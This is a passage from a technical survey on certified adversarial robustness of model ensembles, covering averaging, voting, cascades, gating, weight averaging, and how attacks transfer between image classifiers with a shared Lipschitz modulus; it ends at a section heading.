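*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines whole probability vectors with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This rule does not preserve $\omega$. When the outputs of three members form an equilateral triangle, small movements of the corners can move the geometric median 4/3 as far as any corner. With four members there may be no modulus at all, because the geometric median of a quadrilateral's corners is where its diagonals cross, and in a very thin quadrilateral, tiny movements of the corners can move that point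 a long way.

Their certificate is still valid because they apply randomized smoothing to the combined classifier, and smoothing works for any classifier.

### The margin of an average

Suppose all the members predict class $c$ at $x$, with margins $m_1, \dots, m_N$. For every rival class $j$,

$$F_c(x) - F_j(x) = \sum_i w_i\bigl(f_{i,c}(x) - f_{i,j}(x)\bigr) \ge \sum_i w_i m_i,$$

so the margin of $F$ is at least the weighted average of the members' margins. Models A, B and C from the earlier example have the Lipschitz bound $L = 2$ and margins 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15. Their plain average has a margin of at least 0.55 and a certified radius of at least $0.55/(2\sqrt2) \approx 0.194$.

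The margin is larger than this if the members have different runners-up. For example, the score vectors $(1, 0.8, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.8)$ each have margin 0.2, but their average, $(1, 0.4, 0.4)$, has margin 0.6.

Putting all the weight on A would certify a radius of 0.318. But the weights have to be the same for every input, and on another input A may have the smallest margin.

Averaging 1-Lipschitz networks gives another 1-Lipschitz function, so an ensemble of them needs no new Lipschitz analysis. *Boosting Certified ℓ_∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* builds ensembles this way and reports a significant gain for small networks.

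### Majority and unanimity

A majority vote among A, B and C cannot change while two of them keep their predictions. A and B both keep theirs under any perturbation smaller than B's radius of 0.212, so the vote has a certified radius of at least 0.212, slightly larger than the average's. For an odd number of members that all agree at $x$, this argument gives a certified radius equal to the median of their radii. Averaging does better when one margin is much larger than the rest. With margins 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, averaging gives a certified radius of 0.177, compared with 0.106 for the vote.

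*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if attacks fool the members independently, the probability that a majority vote fails decreases exponentially with the number of members. If each member fails with probability 0.2, a vote of three fails with probability 0.104 and a vote of eleven with probability 0.012. The paper has similar bounds for weakly correlated members. These are probabilities over inputs, so they do not certify any particular input. Independence is also a strong assumption when an attacker can look for one perturbation that fools several members.

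Under a unanimity rule, the ensemble outputs a class only if all its members predict it, and otherwise rejects the input. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) counts a rejection as safe, so an attack succeeds only if it makes every member predict the same wrong class. If A, B and C all start with the correct class, one robust member is enough to prevent this, so the ensemble is certified against wrong answers within a radius of 0.318. It is certain to keep giving the correct answer only within 0.053, the radius at which all three members keep their predictions. Between the two radii, an attacker may be able to force a rejection but not a wrong answer.

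Certifying members one by one can greatly underestimate their joint robustness. Suppose two models have margins $0.1 - \delta$ and $0.1 + \delta$ after a perturbation $\delta$ of a one-dimensional input. Neither is robust to all perturbations of size 0.2, because the first fails at $\delta = 0.2$ and the second at $\delta = -0.2$. But the margin of their averaged scores is always 0.1, so no perturbation of any size fools both models, and the unanimity ensemble never gives a wrong answer.

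Jonas and Evans turn this into a general test. If the averaged score of the correct class $t$ exceeds that of a wrong class $u$ at some perturbed input, at least one member also scores $t$ above $u$ there, so the members can't all predict $u$. A certificate for the average therefore also certifies the unanimity ensemble. This test can be stricter than checking the members separately, although Jonas and Evans regard it as less strict. In the example with A, B and C, the separate check certifies the unanimity ensemble up to 0.318, and the average does so only up to 0.194. One can run both tests and keep the better result.

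An experiment on MNIST used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.1. Each ensemble member was trained to resist attacks only on images of certain digits, so that the members would have different weaknesses.

| Ensemble | Certified, unanimity | Certified, averaging | Ordinary images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% | none |
| Two models, five digits each | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
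| Five models, two digits each | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten models, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

For majority voting with five models, the member-by-member check certified almost no images. A majority certificate requires three members to be robust on the same image, but each member had learned to protect only two digits. The type of specialisation also mattered, as two models trained to prevent misclassification *into* even and odd digits together certified only 35.6%.

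More voters can also weaken a certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies voting under a different threat, an attacker who changes training labels. Each voter trains on its own part of the data, so one changed label affects only one voter. In one MNIST experiment, the certificate tolerated 356 changed labels with 12 voters but only 82 with 1,200. The paper also reports that a single model trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than the ensemble.

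### Choosing weights and members

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights to enlarge certified margins. For each image and rival class, a verification method gives a linear lower bound on member $i$'s lead, $c_i + \langle a_i, \delta\rangle$, valid for all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation reduces this to $c_i - \varepsilon\|a_i\|_1$. For the weighted ensemble, the guaranteed lead is

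$$\sum_i w_i c_i \;-\; \varepsilon\,\Bigl\|\sum_i w_i a_i\Bigr\|_1.$$

The members' sensitivities $a_i$ can partly cancel when the models are averaged. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $c_1 = c_2 = 0.5$, $a_1 = (4, 3)$ and $a_2 = (4, -3)$. Each member's guaranteed lead is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, so neither has a certificate. Their average has $a = (4, 0)$ and a guaranteed lead of $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so it does have one. This gain cannot be derived from a shared modulus, which contains no information about direction.

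Zhang and colleagues first rescale the models so that their leads are of similar size and no model dominates the ensemble just because its scores are large. They then choose the weights using an objective that penalises small guaranteed leads on the training images. With 12 MNIST models and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this reduced the share of test images without a certificate from 38.60% under plain averaging to 36.61%. With 11 CIFAR-10 models, the share fell from 51.68% to 49.51% at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and from 74.50% to 74.27% at $8/255$. With five models of the same architecture, each trained on a random 80% of the pixels, the best weights were nearly equal, and the gain was 1.1 points on MNIST and zero on CIFAR-10. The optimisation skips images that no member certifies, on the assumption that no weights can help, although the example above shows that cancellation sometimes can.

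Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, ask what makes an ensemble robust at radius $r$. They assume that the gradient of each class score changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Let $m$ be the ensemble's lead over a rival class at $x$, and let $G$ be the gradient of that lead, which is the weighted average of the members' gradients. A Taylor expansion puts the lead at $x+\delta$ within $\beta\|\delta\|_2^2$ of $m + \langle G, \delta\rangle$. The ensemble is therefore robust if, for every rival,

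$$\|G\|_2\,r + \beta r^2 \le m,$$

and it can be robust only if $\|G\|_2\,r - \beta r^2 \le m$. Both conditions favour large margins and gradients that cancel.

For example, two equally weighted members might each have a lead of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2, with $\beta = 1$. The first condition then certifies a radius of 0.26 if the gradients point the same way, 0.34 if they are perpendicular, and 0.77 if they are opposite. The gradients cannot cancel everywhere, though, because the ensemble's lead for "cat" has to fall from positive to negative between a cat picture and a dog picture that every member classifies correctly.

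ReLU networks have no finite $\beta$, so Yang and colleagues combine the members first and then smooth the result with random noise, which gives the ensemble a finite $\beta$. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, a single smoothed model certified 21.9% of images and a plain average of three certified 24.2%. Training three members for large margins and diverse gradients raised this to 30.3%.

Sadig and colleagues tried to increase diversity by training five networks with different amounts of noise, and weighted each network by its certified accuracy on separate validation images. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 1$, the weighted ensemble certified 15% of images, compared with 9% for an earlier weighting method and 6% for a single network. These gains are over a weak baseline, since even the ensemble certified fewer images than Yang and colleagues' single model. The ensemble also took about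 five times as long to run as one network.

### Cascades

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the prediction of the first member that can certify its own output at radius $\varepsilon$. If none can, the cascade returns the last member's prediction without a certificate. Each certificate is valid, but only for the member that produced it. A different member may supply the output at a nearby input, so the certificate does not guarantee that the cascade's prediction stays the same within radius $\varepsilon$.

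Suppose the first model predicts "cat" for $x < 0$ and "dog" for $x > 0$, the second always predicts "cat", and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $x = 0.06$ the first model is too close to its boundary to certify anything, so the second answers "cat" with a certificate. At $x = 0.12$ the first model can certify "dog", so it answers. The two inputs are 0.06 apart, so the cascade's certificate that the answer stays "cat" within 0.1 of $x = 0.06$ is false.

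Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved this failure in general and attacked cascades that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. Their attack searches for a nearby input where the earlier members fail to certify and a later member confidently predicts another class. The table shows five of the 15 cascades.

| Data set and perturbation size | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, correct under attack |
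|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

The attack found false certificates in every cascade. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below its best member's certified accuracy, but in their results this is true of only seven of the 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades' accuracy under attack stayed above their best members' certified accuracy. A stronger attack could lower the cascades' accuracy, whereas the members' certified accuracy is a proven minimum.

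As a sound alternative, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote that also counts certificates. The ensemble outputs the class $c$ with the most votes, and it certifies that prediction if, for every rival $j$,

$$\text{certified votes for } c \;>\; \text{all uncertified votes} + \text{certified votes for } j.$$

Within the radius, certified members keep their predictions. At worst, all the uncertified ones switch to $j$, and $c$ still wins.

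With equal weights, three members that each certify half of the images could together certify up to 75%. Each image needs certificates from two members, so the 150 correct certificates for every 100 images can cover at most 75 images. Reaching that limit requires every certified image to have exactly two certificates. If all three members certify the same half, the vote certifies only that half. If the members certified fewer images and no two certified the same one, the vote would certify nothing.

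In all 23 comparisons that Mangal and colleagues report, the vote certified no more images than the best member, whether the weights were equal or learned. Wong and colleagues had trained each later member only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the certificates hardly overlapped. The equal-weight vote certified as little as 0.01% of images, and the learned weights usually gave over 99% of the vote to one member. When Mangal and colleagues trained three members separately on all the data, the certificates overlapped too much for the vote to improve on the best member.

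### Gates and routing

A gate changes the weights with the input,

$$F(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,f_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1.$$

Mixture-of-experts networks work this way. To bound the response, add and subtract $\sum_i g_i(x+\delta)f_i(x)$:

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) = \sum_i g_i(x+\delta)\bigl[f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)\bigr] + \sum_i \bigl[g_i(x+\delta) - g_i(x)\bigr]f_i(x).$$

The first sum is a weighted average of responses, so its norm is at most $\omega(\|\delta\|)$. In the second, the weights that some members gain equal those that others lose. Let $\mu(t)$ be the largest total weight that a perturbation of size up to $t$ can move between members, and let $D$ be the largest distance between two members' outputs at the same input. Moving weight $\mu$ changes the output by at most $\mu D$, so $F$ has the modulus

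$$\omega(t) + \mu(t)\,D.$$

With $\omega(t) = 2t$, $\mu(t) = 2t$ and $D = 5$, the Lipschitz bound rises from 2 to 12. At an input where the gate weights A, B and C equally, the certified radius falls from 0.194 to about 0.032.

Constant offsets between members don't affect how a fixed average responds to perturbations, but they can affect how an ensemble responds when a gate sets the weights from the input. Two members with constant outputs 0 and 100 don't respond to perturbations, but a gate between them outputs $100\,g_2(x)$, where $g_2(x)$ is the weight on the second member, and this function can be very steep.

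Hard routing gives all the weight to one member. At a boundary between two members' regions, an arbitrarily small perturbation moves all the weight from one to the other, so $\mu(t) = 1$ for every $t > 0$ and the extra term no longer shrinks to zero. The output jumps unless the two members agree there. A cascade is a hard router that uses the members' certificates to choose between them.

An input away from these boundaries can still have a certificate. The router is a classifier whose classes are the members, so it has its own certified radius. Neither the router's choice nor the chosen member's prediction can change within the smaller of their two radii. If the router's radius is 0.14 and it chooses A, the ensemble's prediction is certain up to 0.14. Below 0.053, A, B and C all keep predicting the same class, so the router's choice among them doesn't affect the prediction.

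Some hard routing rules can be certified without analyzing the router separately. Yang and colleagues also study a max-margin ensemble, which uses the prediction of the member with the largest margin. For each class $c$, let $S_c(x)$ be the largest lead that any member gives $c$ over the highest-scoring other class, which is negative if no member predicts $c$. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest $S_c$. Each member's lead has modulus $\sqrt2\,\omega$, because it is a minimum of score differences with that modulus, and the maximum over members preserves it. The prediction therefore cannot change while $2\sqrt2\,\omega(\|\delta\|)$ is below the gap between the two highest values of $S$. For A, B and C, the predicted class has $S = 0.9$ and every other class has $S \le -0.15$, so the gap is at least 1.05, which certifies a radius of about 0.186.

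### Averaging the weights instead of the outputs

Running an ensemble of $N$ networks takes $N$ forward passes. Averaging the weight matrices of networks with the same architecture produces a single network instead. If $\|W_i\|_2 \le s$ for the corresponding layer of every member, then

$$\Bigl\|\sum_i w_i W_i\Bigr\|_2 \le \sum_i w_i\|W_i\|_2 \le s,$$

so the averaged network satisfies the same norm limits and the same layer-product bound. The ball of fine-tuned models around a base model is also closed under weight averaging, because the average of changes with norm at most $\varepsilon_i$ has norm at most $\varepsilon_i$. WiSE-FT, the method from the previous section that moves fine-tuned weights back towards the base weights, is a weighted average of this kind and never leaves the ball.

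Weight averaging does not preserve margins, even for two networks that compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons has weights $(1, -1)$ in both layers and outputs $x$ for every input $x$. Swapping the neurons changes the weights in both layers to $(-1, 1)$ but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network with only zero weights, which outputs 0 for every input, whereas averaging their outputs gives $x$.

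Orthogonal layers have a similar problem. The average of two orthogonal matrices has spectral norm at most 1, so the modulus $\omega(t) = t$ still holds, but the average is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging rotations by 0 and 60 degrees gives a matrix that multiplies every length by 0.87, and this shrinkage compounds with depth. With the exponential parameterization, one can instead average the unrestricted matrices $\theta$, which in this example gives a rotation by 30 degrees. This preserves lengths, although the margins may still change.

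## Do models with a small shared modulus fail on the same inputs?

A prediction may or may not change under a perturbation larger than its certified radius. Models A, B and C from the earlier example have certified radii of 0.318, 0.212 and 0.053, so a perturbation of size 0.4 might change the predictions of all three, some or none. This uncertainty matters to anyone who runs several models in order to detect one model's errors by using the others.

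The transfer rate, the usual measure of shared failure, is how often a perturbation that fools one model also fools another. A small shared modulus does not determine this rate. Two identical models share a modulus and fail on exactly the same inputs, but the lines $Lx$ and $-Lx$ also share a modulus and move in opposite directions whenever $x$ changes.

### What makes two models respond alike

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the leads that two models give the correct class over some rival. For a small perturbation, $q$ changes by about $\langle \nabla q, \delta\rangle$. The perturbation of length $r$ that lowers $p$ fastest points against $\nabla p$, and it changes $q$ by about

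$$-\,r\,\|\nabla q\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A shared modulus limits the length of the gradients but not this angle.

Suppose both leads are linear with slope 1 and equal 0.3 at $x$, so both predictions are certified up to radius 0.3. A perturbation of length 0.4 aimed at the first model lowers its lead to $-0.1$. If the two gradients are aligned, the second model fails too. If they are 60 degrees apart, the second model's lead falls only to 0.1. At 90 degrees it stays at 0.3, and at 180 degrees it rises to 0.7.

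Two models can share a weakness even when an attack on one fails to transfer to the other. When the two directions are 60 degrees apart, a perturbation halfway between them lowers both leads by $0.4\cos 30° \approx 0.35$, which is enough to change both predictions. The transfer rate only measures how often an attack on one model also works on another.

Shared pretraining is one reason gradients align. Suppose several models use the same frozen encoder $E$ and differ only in their classification heads. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the embedding by the same $u = E(x+\delta) - E(x)$ in every model. If the heads are linear, model $i$'s lead changes by $\langle w_i, u\rangle$ for some vector $w_i$. Heads that learned to separate the same classes from the same embeddings are likely to have similar $w_i$. Models with separate encoders can also rely on the same features of the data, such as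 the outline of an animal.

If two models are close enough, an attack on one is certain to transfer to the other. Suppose the scores of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\eta$ at every input. If $f$ predicts a wrong class at $x+\delta$ with a margin above $\sqrt2\,\eta$, then $g$ predicts the same wrong class, by the earlier argument about agreement between predictions. With $\eta = 0.01$, a margin of 0.015 is enough. The closeness that lets one model's certificate cover another therefore also makes attacks transfer.

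### The conjecture about clipped networks

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran conjecture in *LOTOS* (2024) that lowering the Lipschitz constants of networks makes attacks transfer between them more often. They lower the constants by clipping, which caps the spectral norm of every layer at a chosen value $C$. One reason they give is that a tighter cap reduces the set of functions the networks can learn, so separately trained networks are more likely to be similar.

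They also prove a proposition about the average losses of two models $F$ and $G$. Let $R_F$ and $R_G$ be these averages on clean inputs, and let $R_F'$ and $R_G'$ be the averages after perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ that were crafted on $F$. If both losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ with respect to the input, then

$$|R_F' - R_G'| \le 2L\varepsilon + |R_F - R_G|.$$

A perturbation can raise one loss by at most $L\varepsilon$ and lower the other by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the gap between the losses at any input grows by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Averaging gives the result.

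Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues present this as an indication, not a proof, that transfer increases, and the indication is weak. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and clean losses of 0.20 and 0.25, the perturbed losses can differ by at most 0.25 if $L = 1$ and by at most 2.05 if $L = 10$, but they may also stay close when $L = 10$. As $L$ shrinks towards zero, the losses stay close because no perturbation changes either of them much, so there are no successful attacks left to transfer.

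### The experiment with three ResNet-18 models

To test the conjecture, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 image classifiers, some without clipping and others with every layer clipped to the same $C$. They removed the batch normalization layers, which interfere with clipping. For every ordered pair of models in an ensemble, they attacked the first and tested the perturbed images on the second. They counted only images that both models had originally classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the first. They averaged each result over three ensembles trained from different random seeds.

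As $C$ decreased, the individual models became more accurate under attack, and the average transfer rate between them rose. The pattern was the same with batch normalization. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (December 2025), restates the conjecture and the experiment.

A related test shows how large the effect can be. Its attacks come from surrogates, which are ResNet-18 models trained separately from the ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of three-model ensembles on the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for LOTOS, the remedy described below.

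| Surrogate's layers | Unclipped ensemble | Ensemble clipped to 1 | LOTOS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clipped to 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping doubled the ensemble's accuracy against attacks from an unclipped surrogate but barely improved it against attacks from a surrogate with the same cap. At 0.8, the clipped ensemble did slightly worse than the unclipped one against these same-cap attacks. Testing the clipped ensemble only against unclipped surrogates would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

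The rising transfer rate between members is harder to interpret because it is a conditional probability. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose this definition so that the rate would not depend on the models' accuracy or on how often the attack succeeds on the first model. But clipping changes which images enter the calculation. Suppose an attack on one unclipped model succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images, and 360 of these also fool a second model, so the transfer rate is 40%. If clipping reduces these numbers to 600 and 300, the rate rises to 50%, although the two models now fail together on fewer images. The images on which the attack still succeeds are probably the hardest ones, and they may be hard for both models even if the models' gradients are no better aligned than before.

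### Making the layers sensitive to different directions

LOTOS, short for layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles, keeps the cap on the spectral norms and adds a penalty for shared directions. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices of the same layer in two members, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the unit vectors that they stretch most. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\|Av_B\|_2 - \mu) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\|Bv_A\|_2 - \mu),$$

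where $\mu$ is the length that the penalty tolerates. For example, let $\mu = 0.8$ and $A = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.2)$. If $B$ equals $A$, the penalty is 0.4. If $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.2,\ 1)$, it is zero. Both versions of $B$ have spectral norm 1, so the penalty affects the direction of the response and leaves the shared Lipschitz bound alone.

The method cannot diversify the orthogonal layers described earlier. They preserve every length, so $\|Av_B\|_2$ is always 1 and the penalty is the same for any pair.

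LOTOS reduced the transfer rate between members, though it made each member somewhat less robust. It also made larger ensembles worthwhile. The next table averages over attacks from unclipped surrogates and surrogates clipped to 1, again without batch normalization.

| Training | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
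| LOTOS | not applicable | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Going from one model to nine gained about one percentage point with or without clipping, so the shared failures are not limited to networks with small norms. With LOTOS, going from three models to nine gained 13 points. All these attacks came from surrogate models outside the ensemble, so the results do not measure the ensemble's robustness to a perturbation designed to fool all its members at once.

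The results differ with other defences. TRS, an earlier method that pushes the members' gradients apart, reached 30.8% alone and 41.5% with LOTOS in a separate CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18 ensembles. Adversarial training reached 60.1% without LOTOS and 61.7% with it.

The penalty normally uses only the direction that each layer stretches most. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support this with a theorem about convolutions with one input channel, one output channel and wrap-around edges. They prove that if the first layer barely responds to the direction the second layer stretches most, it also responds little to the second layer's next few directions. The proof assumes that these directions are also consecutive when ranked by how much the first layer stretches them, which need not be true.

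For example, let the second layer replace each number $x_i$ in a long even-length list with $(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1})/2$. Its two top directions are the constant list and the list that alternates between 1 and $-1$, and it preserves the norm of both. A first layer that computes $(x_i - x_{i-1})/2$ sends the constant list to zero but preserves the norm of the alternating one. The theorem therefore fails as stated. The experiments still support the shortcut, since penalising up to 15 directions instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than a percentage point.

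### Why batch normalization complicates the result

Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output using statistics of the training data and a learned factor. In a trained network this is a linear step that can stretch vectors a great deal, so capping the norm of the preceding convolution at 1 does not cap the norm of the two steps combined. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny shows that batch normalization can even counteract the cap, because the batch normalization layer's norm grew as the cap on the convolution became tighter.

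The thesis measures the consequence for single ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped, with batch normalization | 94.8% | 22.2% |
| Clipped to 1, with batch normalization | 95.3% | 24.5% |
| Clipped to 1, without batch normalization | 92.1% | 41.4% |

With batch normalization, clipping hardly affected robustness, and LOTOS helped less, raising the accuracy of clipped three-model ensembles under attack only from 35.2% to 36.3%. The experiments without batch normalization are therefore the better evidence about small Lipschitz constants. Even in those, $C$ caps the Lipschitz constant of each layer, not that of the whole network, whose bound also depends on its skip connections.

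### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacked images found during training. It gives no proven bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the network may be steep elsewhere. Studies of adversarially trained models therefore provide some evidence about robust models in general, but only indirect evidence about models with a small shared modulus.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 image classifiers on ImageNet and compared them with standard versions of the same architectures. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with standard and adversarially trained versions of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on perturbed versions of 2,000 images, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

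| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained targets were most resistant to attacks generated on standard surrogates and least resistant to attacks generated on other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues attribute this to shared features. In their example image of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and parts of the background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape is more likely to affect other models than one that disrupts a texture only one network uses.

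The size of the perturbations limits what can be concluded from these numbers. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 of its 255 steps, whereas the defended models had trained against changes of 2. Direct attacks of size 5 already reduced the accuracy of all 36 to between 3% and 13%. The test also counted images that a target misclassified before any attack, and the adversarially trained models classified only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly.

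Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a perturbation budget of 16/255 overstates transfer because perturbations that large can damage the image's content. In their test at that budget, perturbations crafted on a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard classifiers 6.2% of the time, while those crafted on an adversarially trained transformer fooled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time. Both attacks had the same budget, so perturbation size alone cannot explain the difference. The result fits the idea that attacks on robust models alter features that many models use.

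Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a limit of 4/255 and 500 images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. With these settings, attacks generated on one of four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures fooled the others in 5.8% of cases on average. Attacks generated on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in only 0.4% of cases, compared with about 7% for attacks generated on the other three adversarially trained architectures. So a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer when the training differs, but it can still matter when the training is the same, as Awad and colleagues found for standard models from the same family.

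Robust models are hard to fool even with a direct attack, so Wang and colleagues also divide each transfer figure by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. A direct attack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images, so a transfer figure of 7% becomes about 0.22. For the 12 pairs of adversarially trained classifiers, this ratio lies between 0.10 and 0.32. The models share some weaknesses, but at this perturbation size, transferred attacks fail on most of the images where direct attacks succeed.

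To test whether the gradients align, Wang and colleagues labelled each colour value in an image $+1$, $-1$ or 0, according to whether the gradient there was clearly positive, clearly negative or negligible. They then computed the cosine similarity between two models' labels. The similarity was near zero when one or both classifiers had standard training, and positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers. Pairs with higher similarity also had more transfer, as the gradient formula predicts.

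### Models built on common parts

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from public pretrained networks, or backbones, in 21 families, using four fine-tuning techniques and four data sets. Each classifier served as the target, and others fine-tuned from the same backbone served as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. Some surrogates shared more with the target than others, such as its data set or depth of fine-tuning.

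Attacks from these surrogates succeeded almost as often as direct attacks on the target. An attack that used only the backbone, with no knowledge of the fine-tuning, outperformed a strong method that queries the target many times. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the target was made. This matches the argument about a common encoder, although full fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Their success measure counts every error on the perturbed images, including errors the target would have made on the clean ones.

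Attacks do not always transfer between models with common pretraining. Wang and colleagues tested FARE and SimCLIP, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of the image encoder CLIP, in a system that answers questions about pictures. Attacks crafted with the original CLIP never fooled the system when it used FARE or SimCLIP. Attacks crafted with FARE succeeded against SimCLIP in 11.6% of cases, nearly as often as direct attacks (12.8%). Adversarial fine-tuning apparently removed the weaknesses that the two encoders inherited from CLIP and gave them new ones in common.

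Wang and colleagues found much more transfer between purifiers, which filter or regenerate an image to remove perturbations before classification. They placed eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50, and perturbations crafted through a ninth purifier fooled the eight systems 58.0% to 96.2% of the time. The shared classifier contributed to this but was not enough on its own, because perturbations crafted through a simple averaging filter fooled one of the stronger purifiers only 7.4% of the time.

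### Does diversity make a majority vote robust?

The 2025 paper on Rashomon sets reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A Rashomon set contains all the models that fit the data almost equally well, and such models can differ widely in their weaknesses. As explained in the previous section, if attacks fool the members independently, each with probability 0.2, a majority vote of eleven is wrong with probability only 0.012.

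The ResNet-18 ensembles give a rough test of independence. A single clipped model classified 26.2% of the attacked images correctly. If three such models failed independently, at least two would be right with probability

$$3(0.262)^2(0.738) + (0.262)^3 \approx 0.17.$$

The three-model ensemble was right on 26.4% of images, almost the same as a single model, as expected if its members failed on the same images. The comparison is only approximate, because an ensemble can be right without a majority of correct members if the wrong votes split or if it averages scores. The comparison also shows that independence helps only if each member is right more than half the time. Below that level, adding independent voters makes a correct majority less likely.

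The Rashomon result also covers weakly correlated members, but even a moderate correlation can keep the ensemble's failure probability from approaching zero as members are added. Suppose each member fails with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3 all members share the same outcome, and otherwise they fail independently. The correlation between any two members is then 0.3, and the transfer rate is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. A majority vote of three members fails with probability 0.133, and a vote of eleven with probability 0.068. The probability cannot fall below $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, however many members the ensemble has.

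LOTOS shows that training can make members fail together less often, which supports the case for diversity. But a correlation measured with one kind of attack may not hold for another. The clipped ensemble's accuracy was 39.0% when the surrogate was unclipped and 13.9% when it was clipped to 1, and an attacker can choose the surrogate. The vote counting described in the previous section avoids this problem because it uses each member's certificate for the given input and requires no assumption about correlation.

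## What does high input dimension do to a shared modulus?

An MNIST digit has input dimension $d = 784$, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528. The definition of a shared modulus does not depend on $d$, and a network of 1-Lipschitz layers has $\omega(t) = t$ for every $d$. But in high dimension, checking that two models agree takes far more points, and on some kinds of data a small modulus allows only very small margins.

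### Counting the points in a net

With a shared modulus, one can check whether two models agree by testing them at finitely many points, provided that every input lies within some distance $h$ of a test point. For $h = 0.1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the inputs within $h$ of a test point form a cube of side 0.2. Five of these cubes fit along each axis, so $5^d$ of them cover the box $[0,1]^d$, and no smaller number is enough because each cube has volume $0.2^d$. The check therefore needs 25 points for $d = 2$, about 9.8 million for $d = 10$ and about $10^{2147}$ for $d = 3072$.

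A smaller modulus allows a larger $h$, but this hardly helps unless $h$ reaches 0.5. Covering the box takes $\lceil 1/(2h) \rceil^d$ points. If $h$ is at least 0.5, that is a single point at the centre. For any smaller $h$ it is at least $2^d$, which is about $10^{925}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. At that dimension, covering the whole box is feasible only when the models change so little across it that comparing them at the centre is enough.

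### Counting the functions in a family

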